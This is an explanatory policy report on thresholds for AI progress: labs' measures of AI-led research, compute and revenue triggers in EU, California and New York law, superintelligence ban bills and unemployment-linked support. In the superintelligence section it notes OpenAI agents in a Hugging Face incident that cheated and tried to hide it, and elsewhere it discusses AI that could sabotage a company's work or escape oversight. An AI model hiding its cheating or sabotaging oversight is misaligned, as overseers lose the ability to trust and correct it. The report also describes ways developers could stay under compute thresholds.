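The third approach measures what AI produces. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026, according to The State of AI.

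AI can write a large share of a company's code without replacing any of its programmers. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might still write 100 while Claude writes another 900, mostly tests and small tools that she would never have bothered to make. Claude's share would be 90%, but it would not have taken over any of her work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written might be less than twice as productive, for the similar reason that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value.

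Even valuable code speeds up research only until another part of the work limits progress. If a researcher spends half her time coding and AI eliminates that time, she can at most double her output, because the rest of her work takes as long as before. Thomas Kwa of METR uses this kind of model to argue that a large increase in code can accompany a much smaller increase in research. Anthropic reported in its filing that code per engineer had risen to more than 45 times its 2024 level, while estimates of how much faster its models were improving centred on a factor of about two. The Next Web reports that people's capacity to review code had become the bottleneck.

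Anthropic's other figure is closer to the threshold. It comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much AI research and development AI itself performs. By this measure, Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure alongside two others, on how well people oversee AI agents and how Anthropic divides its computing power.

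The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. This is a remarkable rise, but it does not show that Claude has replaced a quarter of the researchers, or any of them. If the staff still do 100 units of work and Claude adds 35 units that nobody had time for, Claude leads 35 of the 135 units, or 26%. The work it leads may also be the easiest to hand over, and people still supervise it.

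Anthropic's models rated who had led each piece of work. They might give Claude too much credit for a project if its crucial idea came from an unrecorded conversation over lunch. Automated judges can also be badly wrong, as when one nearly tripled GPT-5.5's score on the Remote Labor Index. People, ideally from outside Anthropic, could check a random sample of the ratings.

OpenAI publishes a different measure, the number of "agent-workdays" its research organisation uses for every day of human work. Fortune (2026) reported that the figure was 3.1 in mid-August. The measure counts effort, so an agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds as much as one that makes a discovery. If a day's work by an agent were as good as a person's, AI would be doing about three-quarters of OpenAI's research. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which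 can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. The High threshold requires the equivalent of a mid-career engineer, though an intern for every researcher seems close to it.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Even if they were four times as productive, then, progress might not be four times as fast. The policy's example helps to show how large the difference between the gain in productivity and the gain in progress is.

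In the example, computing triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, which multiplies to a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing still only triples, algorithms must become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one year.

Researchers also need computers to try out their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. Let *L* be the increase in effective research labour. If computing for experiments stays the same, then

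speed of algorithmic progress = √*L*.

To make algorithmic progress three times as fast, *L* must be nine. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithmic progress would be 1.41 times as fast and overall progress about 1.21 times as fast. Cotra herself estimates that labour must speed up four to nine times to double overall progress at first, and perhaps ten times to keep it doubled, because the easiest ideas run out sooner.

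Anthropic once wrote that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed uplift was fourfold. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that researchers would need to work only about five times as fast. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now informally report a twelvefold uplift from internal models. Taken at face value, that would be enough to cross the threshold by Redwood's estimate but far too little by Anthropic's.

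### November 2026: a threshold crossed by expectation

Measuring the models' progress directly avoids this conversion. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

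People could honestly disagree, given these numbers, about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who also works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought it had. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a speed-up of more than two plausible, and that METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97.

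Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. In the 2 November version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The model did not seem close to replacing the research staff.

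Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, published on the eve of the listing, that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic could easily have waited for clearer evidence, so the decision counts in its favour, but its motives were mixed. Crossing the threshold brings extra safety work, but investors may like to hear that a company's research is accelerating. A company can also be sued for hiding a known risk from investors, which gave Anthropic a reason to be candid that a voluntary policy does not provide.

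Some of the planned precautions were already in place. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

### Moving thresholds and a fading baseline

Anthropic has revised its threshold repeatedly as its models have improved.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
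| March 2025 | It splits the threshold in two: fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| February 2026 | It rewrites the policy and drops the entry-level threshold |
| April 2026 | It specifies that progress in AI capabilities must double, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | It excludes cases in which AI research speeds up but overall progress does not |

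The February change is the most awkward because of its timing. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later, so a reader could reasonably suspect that Anthropic changed the threshold because a model was about to cross it.

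A more charitable explanation is that the old threshold had become largely redundant. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to write a report identifying the risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already committed to writing such reports for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The new policy also covers AI that could sabotage a company's work, under a separate heading that applies whether or not the AI could replace a researcher.

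The rewrite also weakened the consequences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy promised a pause if Anthropic could not implement the safeguards in time. The company now argues that pausing while others continue could leave the least careful developers in the lead. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises people had relied on in making important decisions.

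Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from another cause. For example, a chip shortage might have halved the pace of AI progress if AI systems doing research had not exactly made up the loss. AI would have doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it, but the pace would not have changed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. This is sensible if the danger is runaway acceleration, but less so if the danger is that people no longer understand the research. The revision took effect a week before the date of the models that Anthropic assessed in its August report.

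OpenAI has kept a fixed baseline, the way its researchers worked in 2024, which captures gains that accumulate over several years. If each year's model makes researchers 30% more productive, a comparison with the previous year never shows a doubling, but after three years they are 2.2 times as productive as at the start. However, the baseline becomes harder to remember over time. Many of OpenAI's researchers joined after 2024, and those who were there had already used AI for some of their work. OpenAI could still apply the test properly if it had timed a sample of ordinary research tasks in 2024 and kept the results.

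### Who checks the company's judgement?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its risk assessments. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for also judging its own risks. AI self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 report without an outside evaluator, and OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement or "several months".

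The companies can answer that they publish their reasoning and let outsiders examine it. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and share an unredacted copy with at least 200 employees, who may notice if the public version is misleading. Its outside reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements. METR did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), writing that July's models might already have crossed the threshold.

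Review is much less useful to the public when the evidence stays secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate for this subject in particular, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions.

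Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. The November determination may not have triggered that requirement, because it was based on future models and the company did not think any current model had crossed the threshold.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes stopping development when a model can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person two months. An independent body, rather than the company, would measure this and decide whether the threshold had been reached, but it would still need suitable tasks. In the first half of 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Two months of full-time work is about 20 times as long.

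## Thresholds in safety law: compute, revenue and capability

The European Union, California and New York have enacted safety laws for the most advanced AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI can't rewrite these laws as they can their own safety frameworks. None of the laws uses AGI as a trigger. Each relies mainly on a training compute threshold, which is set by the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). California and New York add a revenue threshold for their heavier duties.

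### The enacted tests

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". "General-purpose" is a much broader category than AGI, covering any model that can competently do a wide range of tasks, as ordinary chatbots have for years. A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the Act compares it with other AI rather than with people. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception that doesn't pose systemic risk.

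The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors to consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. If a developer makes a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the Act presumes that the model has a high impact on the market. This is the nearest the Act comes to an economic test of AI. The number of business users is a reasonable guide to how far a fault could spread, but a mediocre model with enough customers would meet the test.

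California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more obligations. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that it is the same as the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded.

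| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main duties above the lines | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risk and report on internal use | Publish safety protocols and report incidents |
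| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore gives legal force to capability thresholds that each company chooses for itself.

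New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

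### Why the laws count calculations

SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. Under the law, the department should look for a test that is simple, that lets a developer tell before training whether the law will cover it, and whose result outsiders can verify. AGI would be a poor threshold by all three criteria. A developer can plan how many operations to use in training, but it can't know in advance whether the model will outperform people at most valuable work, and experts may still disagree after training ends.

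Compute has also been a fair guide to what a model can do. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities by tracking the resources that companies put into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. But Caputo sees growing evidence that this period is ending, as developers get more of their gains from other methods.

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including the technologies that could lead to AGI. The act makes AGI a subject of study only, so no company's duties would change if the committee concluded that AGI had been achieved.

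An executive order of June 2026 comes closer to a capability trigger. It lets developers give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify through a classified benchmarking process. Developers would find it hard to train for a secret test, but they also can't tell beforehand whether their model will qualify. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) stresses that the scheme is voluntary and that the order authorises no mandatory licensing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the policy group ARI, however, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. If ARI is right, the scheme is largely not voluntary in practice.

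### Staying under a compute line

The simplest way for a developer to avoid a compute threshold is to stop training just short of it. It can also count less of the compute it used. Suppose its records for a new model look like this.

| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Using a larger model to write training data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
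| Discarded training branches | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.15 × 10²⁶ |

SB 53 expressly counts the first two rows, which leave the model 20% below the threshold. It doesn't mention the other two. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting those as well, because a developer could otherwise hide much of its development process. By that method, the model is 15% above the threshold.

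*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, raises harder cases. If a model goes on learning after its release, does all the computing it uses from then on count as training? If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, does the law cover the new model? Legislators could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and a model could then count as a frontier model in one state but not in the other.

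Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, is a more serious gap. The small model may keep much of the larger one's ability while using a tiny fraction of the computing. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, whereas California's SB 53 has no explicit rule for them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final RAISE Act follows SB 53 on which models it covers, so it probably no longer includes the distillation rule.

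Two companies could also divide the training. Suppose one pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it to another, which uses a further 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. The finished model exceeds California's threshold, because SB 53 adds later training to the original run. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so the buyer's lawyers could argue that neither company qualifies. A court might well reject that argument, since accepting it would defeat the purpose of adding the stages together.

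A capable model can fall below the compute threshold even when its developer isn't trying to avoid it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP but beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Much of this performance came from a method that lets a model think longer about each question, which uses computing power after training. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will also cover models that are years behind the best ones, and regulators will have more paperwork from companies that pose little danger.

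### A dangerous model at a small company

California's legislators added the revenue threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a rough measure of what a company can afford, but it doesn't measure how dangerous its models are.

Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue raises $600 million from investors and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its scientists find that the model gives expert help with making a dangerous virus. Under California's SB 53, the start-up is a frontier developer, but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law does not require it to write a safety framework or publish an assessment of the danger.

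If a software company with $600 million in revenue then bought the start-up, all the heavier duties would apply, even though the model had not changed. In the EU, the company's size would have made no difference, because the model is far above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that this may require another law. Still, a company that can afford to train such a model can surely afford to write a safety framework. In practice, the revenue threshold gives the most relief to laboratories that are funded by investors and have few customers.

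The revenue threshold also lags behind growth. A company whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028. Its models could have reached tens of millions of people by then.

Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding the threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. But SB 53 defines an affiliate as a company that controls the developer or is under common control with it. A rich company might own 30% of a laboratory, supply its computers and have exclusive rights to its models without legally controlling it. Only the laboratory's revenue would then count.

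### Regulating companies by research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies instead of models, much as American banking law imposes different duties on banks of different sizes. In their sample wording, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to spend that much this year. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

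This wording includes a human-level standard as an aim of the research. Research counts if it has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least about as well as a typical person. A court would find this aim much easier to establish than the arrival of AGI, since the leading laboratories advertise the aim on their websites.

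The best argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that many dangers don't come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a research secret that would let a hostile government build powerful models, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together, each below the compute threshold, might be as dangerous as a large one. A rule for companies can cover all of these cases, and nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

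Ball and Ramakrishnan also don't simply use dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because a developer that took on heavy duties as soon as it found that its model could deceive people would have a reason not to look. They think much of the purpose of early regulation is to find out what the dangers are, so it makes little sense to wait for agreement on them before regulating.

A company could divide its research among several legal entities, each spending $900 million, to stay under a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already deal with such schemes, for example by treating banks under common control as one. Only a handful of companies spend this much on AI, so the evasion would be easy to spot. Disputes over what counts as research might be harder to settle. If a company spends $1.6 billion on computers that serve customers by day and train models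 by night, its accountants have considerable freedom to decide how much of that was research.

The more worrying objection is that the rule would miss dangerous models at smaller companies. Unlike SB 53's revenue threshold, it would cover a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. But the start-up with the virus model spends too little to be covered by the rule, and it falls below SB 53's revenue threshold too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to many developers. They think the largest companies would still need their own rules, but they write of other developers that "we do not have any very good answer".

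Combining these tests would cover more cases than using any one alone. One possible rule would apply to a whole company once it had trained a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would cover a start-up that had trained such a model, whatever its revenue or budget, but a developer of distilled models could still avoid it.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer might never sell its most dangerous model. It could use the model only internally, for example to build the next model if it is very good at AI research, or to make money if it is very good at trading.

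SB 53 covers part of this. Its transparency reports are due when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need one. But a large developer's framework must also deal with internal use, and the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Our imaginary start-up would not have to send any. It could use its virus model internally for years and would have to tell the state only if there was a critical safety incident.

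The EU's strongest powers apply at a later stage still. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself if their documentation is inadequate or its scientific panel issues an alert. The Next Web describes these as powers over models already on the market, not a requirement for approval before release. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra at its own "critical" level for hacking ability when it released the model in September, yet neither the US government nor the Commission had to approve the release.

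### Bills that would ban superintelligence

Two proposed laws would go much further by forbidding companies from building certain systems. Senator Bernie Sanders, with Representative Greg Casar, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on the day Astra was released. The announcement cited OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), involved over a thousand AI agents.

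*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition would also work for AGI. Superintelligence usually means something far beyond human ability, so people who support a ban on it might not expect this one to forbid systems that only match human performance.

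The sponsors seem to have tightened the wording before they introduced the bill three weeks later. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's first definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more until a new federal department had set rules.

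The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress soon, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, also defines superintelligence but would have the government test for it instead of banning it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes such a system as one that could work by itself for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control.

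In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords signed a letter supporting it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government opposed the bill, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were considering narrower measures on national security.

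Sobel has also argued for an amendment to give Britain an AI "kill switch". The amendment defines superintelligence by danger alone, as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* by the campaign group ControlAI.

### Would GPT-6 Astra be illegal?

| Definition of superintelligence | Would it cover Astra? |
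|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks (Sanders–Casar summary) | Probably |
| Beats people in most domains or tasks (Sanders–Casar bill, as reported) | Arguable |
| Works alone for long periods, matches people across most domains and might evade control (S. 2938) | Probably not, but evidence on long tasks would matter |
| Can compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability (UK amendment) | Probably not |

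A prosecutor would have a strong case under the September summary. Astra beats nearly everyone at mathematics, does very well on unfamiliar puzzles and finds software flaws that experts have missed. The defence could point to physical work under OpenAI's Charter, but not here, because the summary covers only cognitive performance. Nor could it rely on Astra's lower ARC-AGI-3 score, because someone can easily modify the system with an adapter and get the higher one.

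The prosecutor could also call Greg Brockman as a witness. He told reporters in September that "I think we're there", which would have described a crime if this law had been in force.

The defence would have a stronger case if the law required Astra to beat people in *most* domains or tasks. It could cite Astra's shortcomings when Epoch AI tested the model on work done by Epoch's staff. The prosecutor could answer that those staff are specialists, and that Astra would easily beat the average adult at much of the same work. American courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and can strike down a law too vague to give fair warning. With 20 years in prison at stake, a judge would probably want a clearer standard than "human".

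Even the word "or" could decide the case. A court might, for example, consider five domains with ten tasks each and find that an AI system beats people at nine tasks in mathematics, nine in programming, and four each in law, design and management. The system would win 30 of the 50 tasks but lead in only two of the five domains. If either count is enough, it would be an illegal superintelligence, even though it is worse than people at most of the tasks in law, design and management.

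The bill's pause on advanced AI would avoid this argument. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a new model of Astra's class would almost certainly exceed the bill's compute threshold. In the bill's first years, that threshold would mostly determine which models were restricted. The definition of superintelligence would matter mainly once the new department began approving systems.

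The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify its own functions, and Casar said the bill would ban systems that display them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection has force on deception, because the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their cheating, as Axios reported, and they were much less capable than any common idea of superintelligence.

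The UK amendment targets danger more directly, and a system could meet its definition while being incompetent at law or design. But the system must meet all three of the amendment's conditions. Astra's hacking ability might satisfy the first, and the Hugging Face incident would be useful evidence on the second if Astra behaved the same way. To prove the third, a prosecutor would have to show that one AI system could upend international stability, and no laboratory has a test for that.

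## Job and income measures as triggers for economic policy

A government can help people who lose their jobs without deciding whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. A bookkeeper who has lost her job to software needs money whether the software replaced her because it is highly capable or because it is cheap. Earnings and job losses are fairly direct measures of the harm that income support, retraining and taxation are meant to address.

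A false alarm also costs the government little, because if it extends unemployment benefits too early, only people who are still out of work when their ordinary benefits end can collect the extra money. Families fall behind on the rent when the extension comes too late.

### Support that grows with unemployment

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. The summary gives no thresholds, but they may come later. OpenAI's list of related projects includes a commission that will link observable signs of disruption to plans for low, moderate and high disruption.

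A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June is more specific. Its main trigger is the US unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments to people who have used them up or cannot find a first job, help for the worst-hit industries |
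| Above historical peaks | Long-term income replacement, with basic income and new taxes among the options to study |

At the second level, Anthropic would also support government rules to slow the pace at which firms replace workers. These rules would reduce AI companies' sales, but the companies could not easily manipulate the trigger, because government statisticians measure unemployment.

The top threshold needs a number because US unemployment has peaked at very different levels, including 14.8% in April 2020 and roughly 25% in 1933. In today's labour force of about 170 million, that difference is about 17 million people.

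Some policies should begin without a trigger. Anthropic wants the investment accounts to start before disruption is visible, because they need years to grow.

### Lessons from extended unemployment benefits

The United States has had an automatic trigger of this kind since 1970. Regular unemployment insurance lasts up to 26 weeks in most states, and the Extended Benefits programme adds 13 weeks where unemployment is high. The basic test uses the insured unemployment rate, which is roughly the share of insured workers who are claiming benefits. The rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

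This rate does not count people who have used up their benefits or people who have never had a job. States may therefore add a second test, based on the ordinary unemployment rate. The three-month average of that rate must be at least 6.5%, and at least 10% higher than in the same months of one of the previous two years. Many states have not adopted this test, so two people in different states who lose identical jobs on the same day can get different amounts of help.

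Anthropic notes that the triggers for extended unemployment benefits can act late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. A 2025 bill would make the triggers act sooner (Office of Senator Bennet, 2025). The extra 13 weeks of benefits would start when a three-month average of state or national unemployment reached 5.5%, or when the national average rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden introduced another bill, under which benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

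Suppose unemployment starts at 4% and rises by a quarter of a percentage point each month, about as fast as it did in 2008 and 2009. If every test used a three-month average, the tests would be met in this order.

| Test | Month in which it fires |
|---|---|
| Half a point above the recent low (2025 bill) | 3 |
| 5.5% (2025 bill) | 7 |
| 6.5% (existing optional test) | 11 |
| 8.5% (Wyden's bill, for 52 weeks of benefits) | 19 |
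| 10% (Anthropic's second level) | 25 |

Someone who lost her job in the first month would run out of regular benefits in about the seventh month, four months before the existing test would be met. By month 25, over 10 million more people would be out of work than at the start.

The fastest test closely resembles a recession signal that the economist Claudia Sahm devised to start payments automatically. Her signal was triggered in the summer of 2024 and no recession followed, but a false alarm of that kind would have cost little.

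The comparison with earlier years is a bigger problem if AI's effects last. Suppose unemployment in a state jumps from 4% to 9% and stays there. The state meets the 6.5% test, but after two years at 9%, unemployment is no longer higher than in either of the previous two years, and the extra benefits stop. This nearly happened after the 2008 financial crisis, so in December 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two. A trigger designed for recessions can shut off while unemployment is still high, so a trigger for AI should use the level of unemployment and not require it to keep rising.

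### Sharing extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) uses company profits as its trigger, rather than jobs or wages. It proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise, long before they earn windfall profits, to donate part of them for the benefit of humanity. The share donated rises as a company's annual profit grows relative to world output. The paper gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion.

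| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice owed | Owed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that, for a company with a 1% chance of ever earning that much, signing in 2019 would have cost about $650 million in present value. They argue that this low expected cost makes the promise acceptable to shareholders and lawful for directors. It is also a reason to sign early, because the clause would be very expensive for a company that already expected the windfall.

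A company selling an ordinary product can pass the lowest threshold, but it would owe only a small share of its profit. Saudi Aramco, the oil company, made a profit of about $161 billion in 2022, when world output was about $101 trillion. If it had signed the agreement, it would have owed roughly $600 million. The 20% rate would start at an annual profit of over $1 trillion today, several times the highest any company has made.

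O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would find loopholes, and the steep jump in rates gives companies a strong reason to look for them. If the company in the example split into two companies with $2.5 trillion of profit each, neither would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. To prevent this, the clause would have to add up the profits of companies with common owners.

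The clause is also unreliable as insurance for workers. If competition between developers passes the gains from AI to customers as lower prices, millions of people could lose their jobs without any developer earning 0.1% of world output. The clause is better suited to addressing the inequality that would follow if one company kept the gains. Unlike a national tax, it could also send money to countries that have no AI companies.

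### Taxing the use of AI

A tax on AI use raises money from the first sale, without waiting for a threshold to be reached. *Token Taxes* proposes a surcharge each time a customer pays to run a model. The revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, even if the computers are elsewhere.

Developers could easily reduce the amount owed under a flat tax per token. GPT-6 Astra needed a third as many tokens as its predecessor on coding tasks, so the tax on the same work would have been a third as large. Developers could also redesign their models so that each token covers more text. *Token Taxes* suggests checking token counts from outside, setting rates by industry norms and, as a last stage, inspecting the developers' systems. A tax on revenue would avoid the need to count tokens, though it would raise less as prices fell.

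Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for governments to change what they tax as the economy changes. Governments might tax tokens while people are still the main consumers, then tax computing hardware if AI systems come to use much of the economy's resources. Anthropic thinks such taxes deserve serious study even though they would reduce its profits.

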